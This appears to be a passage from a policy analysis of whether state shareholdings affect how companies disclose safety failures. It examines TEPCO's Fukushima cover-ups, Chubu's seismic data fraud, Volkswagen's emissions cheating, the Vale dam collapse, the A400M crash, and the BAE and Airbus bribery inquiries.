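TEPCO's own list, *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, describes what its staff did at three nuclear plants, mostly in the 1990s. In 1993 they found a crack in a pipe that sprays water onto the core of Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor. They fitted four clamps and painted them black so nobody would notice. Government inspectors visited the second reactor in 1998 after an anonymous tip about cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. TEPCO deleted the cracks from its report, and someone hid them with a metal plate. In several other cases, the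 English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks that the Japanese version left out.

A worker at General Electric International, which inspected TEPCO's plants, wrote to the authorities under his own name on 3 July 2000. The Japan Times (2002), citing informed sources, reported that the safety agency asked TEPCO the next day to check for irregular reports, that TEPCO said it couldn't confirm any, and that the agency's own inspection in September found nothing. It also reported that on 25 December the agency sent TEPCO the informant's documents, which included his signature. The public didn't learn of the falsified reports until 2002.

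The agency was part of the industry ministry and was also responsible for policy on recycling nuclear fuel. Its officials therefore had to regulate an industry that their ministry wanted to expand, and TEPCO was the largest company in it. The utilities also had ties to the ruling party. In 2001 at least 87 percent of the executives at TEPCO and eight other power companies gave money to the party's fundraising arm. TEPCO said they gave as individuals, but a former director described the money as, in effect, a company donation.

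TEPCO was not publicly owned, but every other reason Konisky and Teodoro give for sparing a public body applied to it. The ministry depended on TEPCO for electricity, its officials shared the company's aims, and the company could appeal to politicians. The leniency had limits once the scandal broke. TEPCO's president resigned, and the government ordered one of the Fukushima reactors to stay shut for a year. But more falsified data was found later, and AP reported that TEPCO would probably escape punishment for some of it because more than three years had passed.

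TEPCO was still privately owned when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. On 14 March it told the authorities that a computer simulation put fuel damage at between 25 and 55 percent. *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’* explains that the company's own manual defined anything above 5 percent as a meltdown. TEPCO didn't use that word, which would have made the damage clear to people outside government, until May.

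In 2016, three lawyers appointed by TEPCO found that its president during the Fukushima crisis, Masataka Shimizu, had told staff not to say "meltdown" in public, and thought it highly likely that the government had pressured him, according to The Japan Times (2016). Someone in the government had been unhappy that TEPCO released a photograph of a wrecked reactor building without warning officials first. Yukio Edano, a senior official at the time, denied that he or the prime minister had asked TEPCO to avoid the word, and South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company* notes that the lawyers had no direct evidence. The lawyers also concluded that the delay in acknowledging the meltdown broke no law. If the government did pressure TEPCO, it did so while managing an emergency, and it succeeded without holding a controlling stake in the company.

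TEPCO was under state control when it apologised in 2016 for having avoided the word "meltdown". Its president, Naomi Hirose, said, "I would say it was a coverup."

Hirose's remark, reported in the Toronto Star's *Japanese utility admits to 'coverup' during Fukushima nuclear meltdown* (2016), described his predecessors' conduct, and TEPCO (2016) added that this conduct did not represent the company of today. Managers find it much easier to admit their predecessors' misconduct than a leak of their own.

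### A state owner and a separate regulator

On 31 July 2012, a government-backed fund put one trillion yen, then about $12.8 billion, into TEPCO. The fund received 50.11 percent of the votes, enough to choose the board, and an option to raise its share to 75.84 percent, according to The Japan Times (2012). That September, Japan replaced its old safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission outside the industry ministry. The two changes came less than two months apart, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects on TEPCO.

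TEPCO's disclosure failures continued in 2013. In May it found high levels of radioactive material in a well near the sea, but for two months it denied that contaminated groundwater was leaking out. It admitted the leak on 22 July, the day after the governing coalition won an upper house election. Earlier that month, the head of the new regulator had said he believed the sea was being contaminated, as Takenaka (2013) reported for Reuters.

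Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Leak of contaminated water at nuclear power plant*, a newspaper editorial, suggested that TEPCO had waited until after the election to disclose the leak. TEPCO denied this. Hirose said the company had wanted to be certain before making such a major announcement, and he took a 10 percent pay cut for one month, according to *TEPCO says was reluctant to worry public over leak*. The timing is suggestive, but TEPCO had kept quiet about awkward facts for years when no election could explain its silence.

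The government's majority stake in TEPCO doesn't seem to have given it early warning of the leak. According to the chief cabinet secretary, the regulator received some data on 18 July, which did not confirm a leak, and TEPCO gave the full data to the regulator and the industry ministry on the 22nd (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)*, 2013). By his account, the ministry got the full data on the same day that the public heard about the leak.

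In the next case, the regulator knew about the problem well before the public did. In January 2014, TEPCO told a working group of the Nuclear Regulation Authority about high radiation readings in a drainage channel, and the regulator gave the company until March 2015 to reduce them. According to Eco-Business, TEPCO later admitted that it had learned in April 2014 that contaminated rainwater was reaching the sea. It told the public only in February 2015. TEPCO had a policy of announcing possible leaks of stored contaminated water but hadn't applied it to rain.

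Nuke Info Tokyo's *What's happening with the contaminated water at the crippled Fukushima nuclear plant?*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, blames the regulator as well as the company. The regulator's chairman replied that his commission couldn't give instructions on everything, including how to use chopsticks. He had a point about the limits of supervision, but an announcement would probably have satisfied local fishermen. After the criticism, TEPCO promised to publish all its radiation data from the plant.

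The new regulator was much tougher over Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large TEPCO plant idle since the aftermath of the disaster. In 2021 it emerged that a worker had entered the control room using someone else's identity card and that security equipment had been broken in several places for long periods. The regulator gave the equipment failures its most serious rating. That April it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which in practice prevented a restart. The regulator lifted the restriction in December 2023, after 4,268 person-hours of extra inspections, according to *Colleague's ID Card Used to Leave Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

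The government held a majority of TEPCO's shares and wanted the plant's earnings, yet its regulator kept the plant idle for more than two and a half years. This is the strongest evidence in the case that a state can discipline its own company. A ban on operating also avoids the main weakness of a fine, because the company loses sales and no other part of the government receives the money.

The ban did not end the plant's security problems. In February 2026 an operator who had left his card behind used a colleague's card to leave a control room, and a gate failed to stop him. Similar faults had been common since about 2016. The two men reported the incident immediately. The regulator gave it the mildest rating, but the governor of Niigata, the plant's prefecture, asked TEPCO in November to look for organisational causes of the repeated lapses.

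### A private company under the same regulator

Chubu Electric, a utility with no controlling state shareholder, shows that a separate regulator doesn't prevent concealment at a private company either. To restart two reactors at Hamaoka, in an area where geologists expect a very large earthquake, Chubu had to show the regulator how violently the ground might shake. The company said it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and picked the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), its employees first chose the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

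The falsification began by about 2012. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that whistleblowers inside the company raised it in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. The regulator reviewed unreliable data for years without noticing. As in the disclosure model, a severe penalty has little effect if the company thinks discovery is unlikely.

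Once it had a tip, the regulator acted very differently from its predecessor in 2000. It investigated for months and suspended its review of the reactors in December 2025, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and the company withdrew its applications. Zhang's *Seismic Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"* (2026), citing Japanese media, reports that the regulator's staff have put the case in the highest of four categories and that a penalty should follow by the end of the year.

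In the TEPCO case in 2000, the informant's name went to his employer's client, while in the Chubu case in 2025, the informant's tip led to an investigation. Both companies were private, so ownership can't explain the difference. The regulator's institutional position is a better explanation, but the 2011 disaster also made Japanese officials and the public far less tolerant of nuclear companies that falsify data.

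### What carries over to a 5 or 10 percent stake

None of this evidence is about a government with a small stake in a utility. Konisky and Teodoro classify each facility as public or private. Their public waterworks include 61 public-private partnerships, but they don't report results for these separately. Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power and TEPCO both have a majority state owner. TEPCO's *Major Stockholders (Top 10 shareholders)* lists the government-backed fund as holding 54.74 percent of the shares in early 2024.

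Some of the reasons for leniency weaken as the state's stake gets smaller. If a government fines a wholly owned company $100 million, it gains $100 million as the regulator and loses the same amount as the owner. With a stake of about 55 percent, like the state's stake in TEPCO, it would lose about $55 million through its shares, and with a 10 percent stake only $10 million. A fine on a company that is 5 percent state-owned is therefore almost as real as a fine on a private one. A partly state-owned company's other investors will also punish it for violations by selling their shares, which can't happen to a city waterworks.

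The funding problem should matter even less for a listed company, which can borrow or sell new shares to pay for safety equipment without asking a city council to raise water rates. If a shortage of money explains most of the extra violations in the American data, those data provide little evidence about a profitable company that is one-tenth state-owned.

Other reasons for leniency may not weaken as the state's stake shrinks. The department that holds the shares may not be the one that receives the fine, so even a small stake gives it a loss with no offsetting gain. A minister who announced the purchase may defend the company for reasons unrelated to the value of the shares. A government that relies on a company's product will hesitate to shut the company down, whether or not it owns shares. TEPCO had that protection, as well as political access, while it was private. A 10 percent state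 stake might add little for a company like that, but a company with few allies in government could gain a good deal from one.

The Chinese study of state investments in private companies is closer to the case in question, but it didn't measure penalties. A similar study comparing fines before and after a government buys a tenth of a company would be a much better test than the TEPCO or Kori cases.

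## Political embarrassment: Volkswagen and Vale

When a company with a state shareholder gets into trouble, a minister has to answer for it in parliament and on television. Managers who depend on that minister's goodwill may keep quiet about a failure they would otherwise report. Volkswagen and the Brazilian mining company Vale are useful tests of this idea because the state was a minority shareholder in both, as it would be with a 10 percent stake.

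### How the failure becomes the minister's

If the brake maker's valve becomes a scandal in June, opposition politicians will ask what the transport minister knew, since the ministry has a director on the board. The minister will look complicit if the director knew in January and negligent if he didn't. Company law may also forbid the director to reveal what he heard in board meetings, which would force the minister to refuse some questions and look evasive.

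Managers who expect this might withhold the news until after an election. They might also keep it from the ministry's director so that the minister can truthfully deny knowing about it, which would defeat much of the purpose of having that director on the board.

Some of the best evidence that companies time bad news to suit politicians comes from China. *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) studied share prices around Communist Party congresses and promotions of senior provincial politicians. Sharp price falls became rarer before these events and more common afterwards, and newspapers published fewer articles about the companies beforehand. The effect was stronger for companies with closer political connections. But the study linked companies to politicians by province, so a company didn't need a state shareholder to be affected.

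There is also a good argument that political embarrassment makes concealment harder. An opposition party gains little from exposing a fault at a private company, but it could bring down a minister by exposing one at a company the minister helps to oversee. The minister's involvement also makes it a better story for journalists. In the earlier model, a political cost of $80 million makes the company hide its failure, but raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 53 percent is enough to make it report the failure.

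### Lower Saxony's place at Volkswagen

The state of Lower Saxony held 20.0 percent of the votes in Volkswagen at the end of 2025, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025*. Porsche SE, which belongs to the Porsche and Piëch families, held 53.3 percent, and Qatar's state fund held 17.0 percent. Lower Saxony also held just over 20 percent of the votes in 2015. Many Volkswagen shares carry no votes, so the state owns only 11.8 percent of the equity, according to *Explainer-Volkswagen Law*.

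The state has more power than these figures suggest. After the European court's 2007 ruling, Germany dropped the cap on other shareholders' votes but kept the 20 percent blocking minority. Volkswagen also lets the state appoint two of the 20 members of its supervisory board, which oversees management, as long as the state keeps at least 15 percent of the ordinary shares. Employee representatives hold ten seats, so they and the state together have a majority, which gives a chief executive good reason to stay on good terms with the state's premier.

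In 2015 the premier, Stephan Weil, and his economy minister, Olaf Lies, held the two seats. Weil told a Bundestag inquiry in 2017 that Volkswagen employed more than 100,000 people in Lower Saxony. He also pointed out that approving new car models is entirely a federal responsibility. The federal government owned no shares in Volkswagen, so the state shareholder and the regulator belonged to different governments.

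### From a road test to the evening news

Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched the full controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

In May 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road tests of three diesel cars by West Virginia University. The two Volkswagens among them far exceeded American emissions limits. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about half a million cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much. CARB and the EPA made clear they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

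Volkswagen confessed to the two regulators on 3 September 2015, after they demanded an explanation, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts. The public found out on 18 September, when the EPA issued a notice of violation.

Weil told the inquiry that he first heard of the cheating on 19 September, from television news. Nobody had told him about the road tests or the American recall. The state government confirmed in its answers in *18. oder 19. September* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2017), a state parliament document, that the supervisory board hadn't heard about the 3 September confession either. By Monday 21 September Volkswagen still hadn't contacted Weil, so his spokeswoman rang the company, and the chief executive called him back.

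The only challenge to Weil's account came from Ferdinand Piëch, the former chairman of the supervisory board. Der Spiegel reported that Piëch had told prosecutors he warned Weil and three other directors in the spring of 2015. All four denied it, and Weil said he knew of no written evidence. If Weil is right, the state received no warning despite holding a fifth of the votes and two seats on the board.

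Weil explained that the recall never reached the board because Volkswagen recalls cars so often that managers report only the larger cases, judged mainly by cost. He said they should have reported this one if they knew it was partly meant to correct an illegal practice. But a director who relies on managers to recognise and report illegal practices will learn very little from managers who want to hide them.

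There is no evidence that Volkswagen's managers considered Lower Saxony's premier when they hid the software that cheated emissions tests, though they may have kept it from him to protect him. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 American guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers couldn't build a diesel engine that would both meet American emissions limits and sell. Employees later misled regulators to keep the software secret. A wholly private carmaker could have had the same motives.

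### A speech that the company read first

On 13 October 2015 Weil told the state parliament that the cheating was irresponsible and completely unacceptable, and that Volkswagen should have admitted it much earlier, according to the official record (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2015). He also praised the company as a pearl of German industry.

The following month, the state government confirmed that Volkswagen had seen the speech beforehand in *Welche Rolle nimmt Ministerpräsident Weil in der Krisenkommunikation von oder für VW* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2015), a reply to opposition questions. It said it showed Volkswagen any ministerial statement that might affect legal proceedings, invited comments and decided for itself whether to accept them. It refused to say what Volkswagen had suggested, citing directors' duty of secrecy and the risk of harm to the state.

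The matter became a scandal only in August 2017, when the newspaper Bild am Sonntag quoted a Volkswagen employee as saying that the company "rewrote and watered down" the speech. Reuters' *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017) reports that Weil called the insinuation baseless and said he had adopted some of the company's comments and rejected others. His office confirmed that the draft had gone to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers. The office said the aim was to avoid legal or factual errors while American lawsuits were pending, according to DW's *Weil says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017). Weil also found the timing suspicious, noting in a speech that month (Niedersächsische Staatskanzlei, *Rede des Ministerpraesidenten anlaesslich der Debatte zur Aufloesung des niedersaechsischen Landtags*) that the story had appeared within 48 hours of the news that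 he had lost his majority.

Weil's defence has some merit. A careless sentence from a member of the supervisory board could have cost Volkswagen a great deal in an American court, and the state would have borne part of the loss. Even so, the parliament heard an account of the scandal that the company responsible had helped to edit. It is well documented that Volkswagen commented on the draft and that Weil accepted some of the comments, but whether they softened his criticism is a matter of inference, and the speech he delivered was fairly harsh. The episode also took place after the scandal broke, so it can't explain why Volkswagen hid the software.

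The opposition watched the government closely. Jörg Bode, a Free Democrat, submitted 50 questions in 2017, many of them about whether Weil had heard the news on 18 or 19 September and from which source. But Bode had sat on Volkswagen's supervisory board as a minister while the company was selling the rigged cars. Dirk Toepffer, who replied to Weil's speech for the Christian Democrats, believed the premier had known nothing and called this one of the faults in the system. He also said members of parliament had a duty to protect the company from unjustified criticism. Nobody in the state parliament seems to have noticed the American road tests in the 16 months after their publication, so the extra scrutiny didn't help uncover the cheating.

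The political damage was small. Weil's party came first in the October 2017 election, and he remained premier until 2025, when Lies succeeded him. If Volkswagen's managers stayed silent because they feared for the state's ministers, they overestimated the danger.

### Regulators with no stake in the company

The American regulators who forced Volkswagen to confess had no shares in the company and few jobs to protect. They also had stricter limits on nitrogen oxides than Europe and could keep the next year's models off the market. It's hard to tell how much their independence contributed compared with these other advantages.

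German politicians had reasons to be lenient with carmakers whether or not the state held shares in them. Most members of the Bundestag supported the governing coalition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* reports that Bundestag members planned to clear the federal government of any responsibility for the cheating, while a European Parliament inquiry found that member states had broken EU law by failing to organise proper checks.

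In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig, who answer to Lower Saxony's justice minister, fined Volkswagen €1 billion. Their office's remark that they couldn't impoverish the company led to the opposition questions in Niedersächsischer Landtag's *VW-Diesel-Affäre* (2018). By August 2017 the scandal had already cost Volkswagen as much as $25 billion, mostly in the United States, according to DW. German law allowed only a small punitive fine, and nearly all of the €1 billion was a confiscation of profits, so the smaller German sum is weak evidence that Lower Saxony was lenient because it owned part of the company. The money also went to Lower Saxony's budget. With 11.8 percent of the equity, the state lost about €118 million through its shares and gained €1 billion, so its financial interest favoured a large fine.

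Fiat Chrysler, which had no state shareholder, hid much the same thing as Volkswagen. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of fitting undisclosed software to about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022. The EPA, which had also caught Volkswagen, found the software after tightening its testing because of that case. Italy's government defended Fiat Chrysler, insisting that its cars complied with the rules, and in 2017 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Italy over its handling of the matter.

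### The state's holdings in Vale

Brazil privatised Vale in 1997 but kept golden shares. These let the federal government veto changes to the company's name, headquarters and mining business, and the sale or closure of its main iron ore operations, but not decisions about dam safety.

The state had more influence through the investment arm of BNDES, the national development bank, and through a group of pension funds for employees of state-controlled companies. The group was led by Previ, the fund for Banco do Brasil's staff, and Banco do Brasil appoints half of Previ's directors. For years these investors owned about 60 percent of Valepar, a holding company with slightly more than half of Vale's votes. Valepar merged into Vale in August 2017, and its owners received Vale shares. At the end of 2018 the pension funds' investment vehicle held about a fifth of Vale, and BNDES held between 6 and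 7 percent. BNDES sold its last shares in early 2021.

The clearest sign of the government's influence came in 2011, when Vale replaced its chief executive, Roger Agnelli. The government had criticised him for laying off workers and investing too little in Brazilian steel mills, and the finance minister discussed his future with the private bank that was Vale's other main Brazilian shareholder. Musacchio and Lazzarini treat the case as a warning that a government can interfere through minority stakes when its allies hold other large blocks of shares. Later managers had good reason to believe they could lose their jobs if they displeased the government.

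### What Vale knew about the dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at Vale's mine in Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais. The mud buried a canteen full of workers and killed 270 people. Just over three years earlier, in 2015, a dam belonging to Samarco, which Vale owned jointly with the Australian company BHP, had collapsed and killed 19 people.

Under Brazilian rules, a mining company hired an auditor to declare its dam stable and sent the declaration to the regulator. Engineers judge stability by a safety factor, the dam's strength divided by the forces acting on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Vale's auditor, the German company TÜV SÜD, calculated a factor of 1.09 in 2018. One of its engineers wrote to colleagues that May that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign the declaration, and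 that he expected pressure from Vale. TÜV SÜD signed in June and again in September.

Vale had other warnings. In June 2018, workers installing drains in the dam caused a leak. That October, an internal report put the dam in an "attention zone" because its estimated risk of failure was twice what the company considered tolerable. These warnings indicated that the dam was weak, but not that it was about to collapse. A panel of engineers later commissioned by Vale's lawyers found that the monitoring instruments had shown no clear sign of imminent failure.

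In November 2019 Brazil's regulator, the National Mining Agency, said that Vale had not properly reported the problems with the drains, and that the agency could have ordered emergency measures if it had received an accurate report. The agency had an interest in blaming Vale, since it had only a few dozen inspectors for hundreds of dams and had relied on the declarations. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide, and accused Vale of keeping a secret list of its most dangerous dams.

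The SEC was able to sue Vale in April 2022 because the company's shares also trade in New York. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016, obtained fraudulent stability certificates and misled investors about the safety of its dams. A database at NYU also records an allegation that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to obtain stability certificates. Vale denied the allegations and promised to defend itself, as Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reports. Vale settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, so the accusations never went to trial.

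### Did the state have anything to do with it?

Much less evidence connects the state's holdings to the silence about the dam. State-linked investors had access to the top of the company, since a former president of Previ chaired Vale's board when the dam collapsed. But no public evidence shows that he, BNDES or any minister knew about the safety factor or wanted it kept quiet. Agnelli's removal may have made managers afraid to bring the government bad news, but they had simpler reasons to hide a weak dam. Losing the declaration could have forced them to stop work at the mine and evacuate the buildings below it.

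The timing doesn't fit the political explanation well either. President Jair Bolsonaro had been in office for only 24 days when the dam collapsed, so his government could easily blame others. The vice-president said the government was considering whether it could remove Vale's managers, but the president's chief of staff soon ruled out intervening. Vale's chief executive stepped aside in March, after prosecutors and police recommended it.

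Minas Gerais owned no shares in Vale but also had a strong interest in the company, because the state depended on mining for jobs and revenue. Its environmental council approved an expansion of the Brumadinho mine in December 2018, the month before the disaster.

The Pittston Company, which had no state shareholder, behaved similarly at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972. Its coal-waste dam gave way after days of rain and killed 125 people. Staff had seen the water rising, but told the local authorities that everything was under control and didn't warn the people living below. West Virginia sued Pittston for $100 million and settled for $1 million in 1977, days before the governor left office. The laws and the engineering were very different from Brazil's in 2019, so the comparison is loose. Still, it shows that a company can give false reassurance about a dam, and a government can treat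 it leniently afterwards, even when the state owns no shares.

Foreign regulators helped much less at Brumadinho than in the Volkswagen case. The EPA could test a Volkswagen on an American road and refuse to approve the next model, but the SEC had no power to inspect a dam in Minas Gerais, and it sued Vale more than three years after the collapse. A foreign regulator can provide early warning of a dangerous product sold in its own market, possibly including an AI model. It can do far less about a dangerous site in the owning government's country, where the people most at risk depend on that government's inspectors.

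## Official secrecy: defence contractors

Official secrecy makes a defence contractor's safety failures harder to discover. The regulators who caught Volkswagen could test its cars on an ordinary road, but nobody outside the armed forces and their suppliers can test a missile, and an engineer who published its test results might go to prison. In the earlier model, a company with only a 30 percent chance of discovery hid its failure even when the regulator waived the penalty for reporting. State shareholders may not be the cause of the secrecy, though, since armies also keep secrets about the weapons they buy from wholly private companies.

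### How outsiders lose the chance to find out

When a government classifies information, only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see it. Suppose the brake maker also supplies an armoured vehicle whose brakes fade on long descents. If the army classifies the vehicle's performance, the company's engineers can discuss the fault with the army but not with a journalist, an academic or most investors. US securities rules forbid companies from including classified information, even in a prospectus.

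The army can still find out, and it has good reason to, because its soldiers drive the vehicle. A government that buys from a company can also write reporting duties into the contract. Since 2008, companies with larger US federal contracts have had to tell the government when they find credible evidence of fraud or bribery connected with the work.

Secrecy can even make a company more open with its customer. If the army keeps the fault confidential, the company's other customers and its lenders can't react to it. Suppose this reduces the loss in the model from $100 million to $40 million, while the chance of discovery stays at 30 percent. Reporting then costs $60 million and hiding costs an expected $72 million, so the company tells the army, although the public learns nothing in either case.

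Military accident investigations also restrict information. European law requires investigators to publish a final report after a serious civil air crash, but it generally doesn't cover military aircraft, so the defence ministry has much more say over what is published. The same ministry may have ordered the aircraft and spent years defending its cost.

Governments also claim exceptions from ordinary oversight by citing the national interest. The EU's founding treaty lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in arms production. According to the UK government (2006), Britain used this exception to ask BAE Systems, its largest defence company, not to notify the European Commission of the military side of a merger. Promises to foreign governments can also limit disclosure. In 1992 Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office,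 examined the defence ministry's spending on an arms deal with Saudi Arabia. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, the auditor produced ten copies of its report but did not publish it, because publication would have broken a confidentiality pledge between the two governments.

These rules apply equally to a contractor with no state shareholder. State ownership could still affect how officials use the rules, because a ministry that holds shares has an extra reason to classify news that would lower the share price. American rules forbid officials to classify information just to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily check the reasons for a decision they can't see.

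### The A400M crash near Seville

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport plane crashed near Seville during a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six crew members. France and Germany each owned about 11 percent of Airbus at the time, and Spain owned about 4 percent. All three were also among the seven countries for which Airbus had developed the plane, at a cost of more than €20 billion. The accident agency of Spain's defence ministry ran the investigation.

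Each engine's computer needs a data file specific to that engine. The Irish Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* that Airbus workers accidentally wiped the files for three engines while installing software. The pilots had no warning until they were in the air. Hepher's *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (2017) reports that the three engines first froze at maximum power. The pilots reduced thrust because controllers had told them to stay at 1,500 feet, and the engines then locked at idle. The plane crashed seconds later.

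On 19 May Airbus told operators to check the electronic control units on every engine, and announced the alert publicly the same day. Defense News' *Airbus warns of possible A400M engine glitch* (2015) notes that Airbus found the potential flaw through internal checks, separately from the official investigation. The company could hardly have waited for the investigators, because a Spanish judge was keeping the flight recorder data secret, according to DW's *Airbus orders A400M engine checks* (2015).

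The alert went to the governments that flew the plane, whether or not they owned shares. Britain, Turkey and Malaysia had A400Ms in service and no stake in Airbus, while Spain had a stake but had not yet received a plane. Airbus would have had strong reasons to send the alert even without state shareholders. Every flight without a warning added to the risk of a second crash from the same fault, which would have killed more people and might have ended the programme.

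Operators didn't get all the information they wanted, though. By early June Airbus had established that none of the delivered planes had the fault, and it saw no reason to keep them grounded. The Royal Air Force nevertheless kept its two planes grounded while it sought more data through the Spanish military investigators, according to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015). Britain had to wait on another country's military inquiry for information, even though it was a founding customer of the programme.

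Within a month, the public knew roughly what had caused the crash. Aviation Week's *Incorrectly Installed Engine Software Caused A400M Crash, Airbus Official Says* reported a newspaper interview in which Airbus's strategy chief, Marwan Lahoud, blamed incorrectly installed software. Airbus then published the investigators' preliminary finding that three engines had stopped responding to the crew, according to AP's *Airbus says 3 of 4 engines failed on crashed A400M*.

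An earlier warning emerged only two years later. In October 2014, seven months before the crash, the engine makers had told Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency that installation errors could erase engine data, and that technicians might not be alerted before take-off. Hepher saw this in extracts from a confidential report that the Spanish investigators finished in the summer of 2017. The investigators concluded that the response was inadequate and that the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the risks.

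In fairness to Airbus, the warning was about human error during installation, whereas the files disappeared because of a technical failure in the first attempt to install the software, and the next attempt didn't restore them. If the report had been public, readers could have judged how much that difference mattered. The safety agency, the engine makers and the Spanish defence ministry declined to comment, and Airbus wouldn't discuss the findings in detail because they weren't public.

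Spain's shares in Airbus don't seem to have softened the investigators' conclusions, since they criticised the company. Spanish officials did side with Airbus in a related dispute. The engine makers said that under civil rules they should have installed the software themselves. Airbus claimed authority under military rules, and the officials agreed that the assembly line was a defence facility outside the civil rules. The officials may have been influenced by the shares, the jobs at the Seville factory, or simply the law. Both sides had an argument, because the A400M is a military plane that, unusually, has a European civil certificate.

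### Britain stops the BAE inquiry

Two inquiries into bribery, though not into safety failures, help to show whether prosecutors treat a defence company more gently when the state owns part of it. In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether BAE had paid bribes in connection with Al-Yamamah, a series of contracts to supply military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The British government held no ordinary shares in BAE, only a golden share. The government had agreed to give up the right to appoint a government director, but kept rules that stopped any foreign investor from holding more than 15 percent (Hansard, 2002). Ministers told Parliament that they couldn't value such shares because nobody could trade them (Hansard, 2003).

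The High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) records that in October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers instead asked the Attorney General to halt the inquiry. They argued that it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and cost Britain its largest export contract in a decade, and that the Saudis would regard compliance with the order as a breach of confidentiality.

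An SFO official replied by quoting an international anti-bribery convention that Britain had signed. Under Article 5, neither national economic interest nor relations with another country may influence such investigations. Government departments supported BAE's concerns, but the Attorney General let the inquiry continue.

In July 2006 the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then threatened to cancel a purchase of Typhoon fighters and to end cooperation on intelligence. The prime minister, Tony Blair, urged the Attorney General to reconsider, and Britain's ambassador told the SFO's director that "British lives on British streets were at risk". The director stopped the investigation on 14 December, saying he had given no weight to commercial interests. The High Court ruled his decision unlawful in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest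 court, overturned that ruling three months later.

None of the arguments recorded in the judgment relies on the golden share. BAE and the ministers who intervened cited an export contract, an alliance and terrorism, and they could have made the same arguments about a company in which the state held no share. The inquiry might also have failed without their intervention, because the Attorney General doubted the evidence and BAE maintained that Saudi Arabia had approved the payments, which would have made them lawful commissions.

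Secrecy continued to protect the decision afterwards. The government withheld details of the threat on national-interest grounds, and the first judge to consider the campaigners' case rejected it without knowing that anyone had made a threat. The government later disclosed some details because the campaigners kept litigating.

The United States also bought weapons from BAE, but its prosecutors had no Typhoon sale to protect and were less accommodating. In 2010 the company pleaded guilty there to conspiring to make false statements about its compliance with anti-bribery law. The charge related partly to the Saudi deal, and the fine was $400 million, according to PBS's *BAE Will Pay $450 Million to Settle Long-Running Bribery Case* (2010). Britain hasn't always protected Saudi military contracts from prosecution either. In 2021 a British court fined GPT, an Airbus subsidiary, £30.3 million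 for corruption over another Saudi programme, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Spotlight raises concerns about a whitewash as National Audit Office releases report* (2025).

### Why Airbus reported itself

Airbus had much larger state shareholdings than BAE, but they did not stop prosecutors from pursuing it. France, Germany and Spain together held about a quarter of the company, and the French and German governments could approve or reject some of its outside directors. In April 2016 Airbus reported itself to the SFO, and in January 2020 it agreed to pay €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States.

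The pressure to report came from UK Export Finance (UKEF), a British government body that backed Airbus's sales. UKEF supports exports, for example by guaranteeing the loans that foreign airlines take out to buy aircraft. In November 2014 Airbus applied for its support for a sale to SriLankan Airlines. According to *Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Airbus SE* (2020), the Crown Court at Southwark judgment that approved the British settlement, Airbus had hired the wife of someone involved in the airline's purchases, through a company that disguised her identity. Airbus employees offered up to $16.84 million and paid $2 million.

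UKEF asked why Airbus needed an agent with so little experience of aviation. Airbus gave misleading and untrue answers, then withdrew the application in March 2015. The next month, UKEF wrote to Airbus, pointing out that UKEF had to report suspicious circumstances to the SFO. Airbus then reviewed its past applications, found inaccurate statements and gave UKEF a detailed account in March 2016. UKEF decided to contact the SFO and made clear that it wanted Airbus to do so too. Both reported to the SFO on 1 April.

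So Airbus came forward when it had very little chance of keeping the matter secret. In the model, once discovery is certain, a company reports if the penalty for reporting is lower than the penalty for getting caught. The judge called UKEF's watchfulness the "true catalyst" and described Airbus's response as slow at first. The company was already worried enough in October 2014 to freeze payments to agents in its commercial aircraft business, about 18 months before it went to the SFO.

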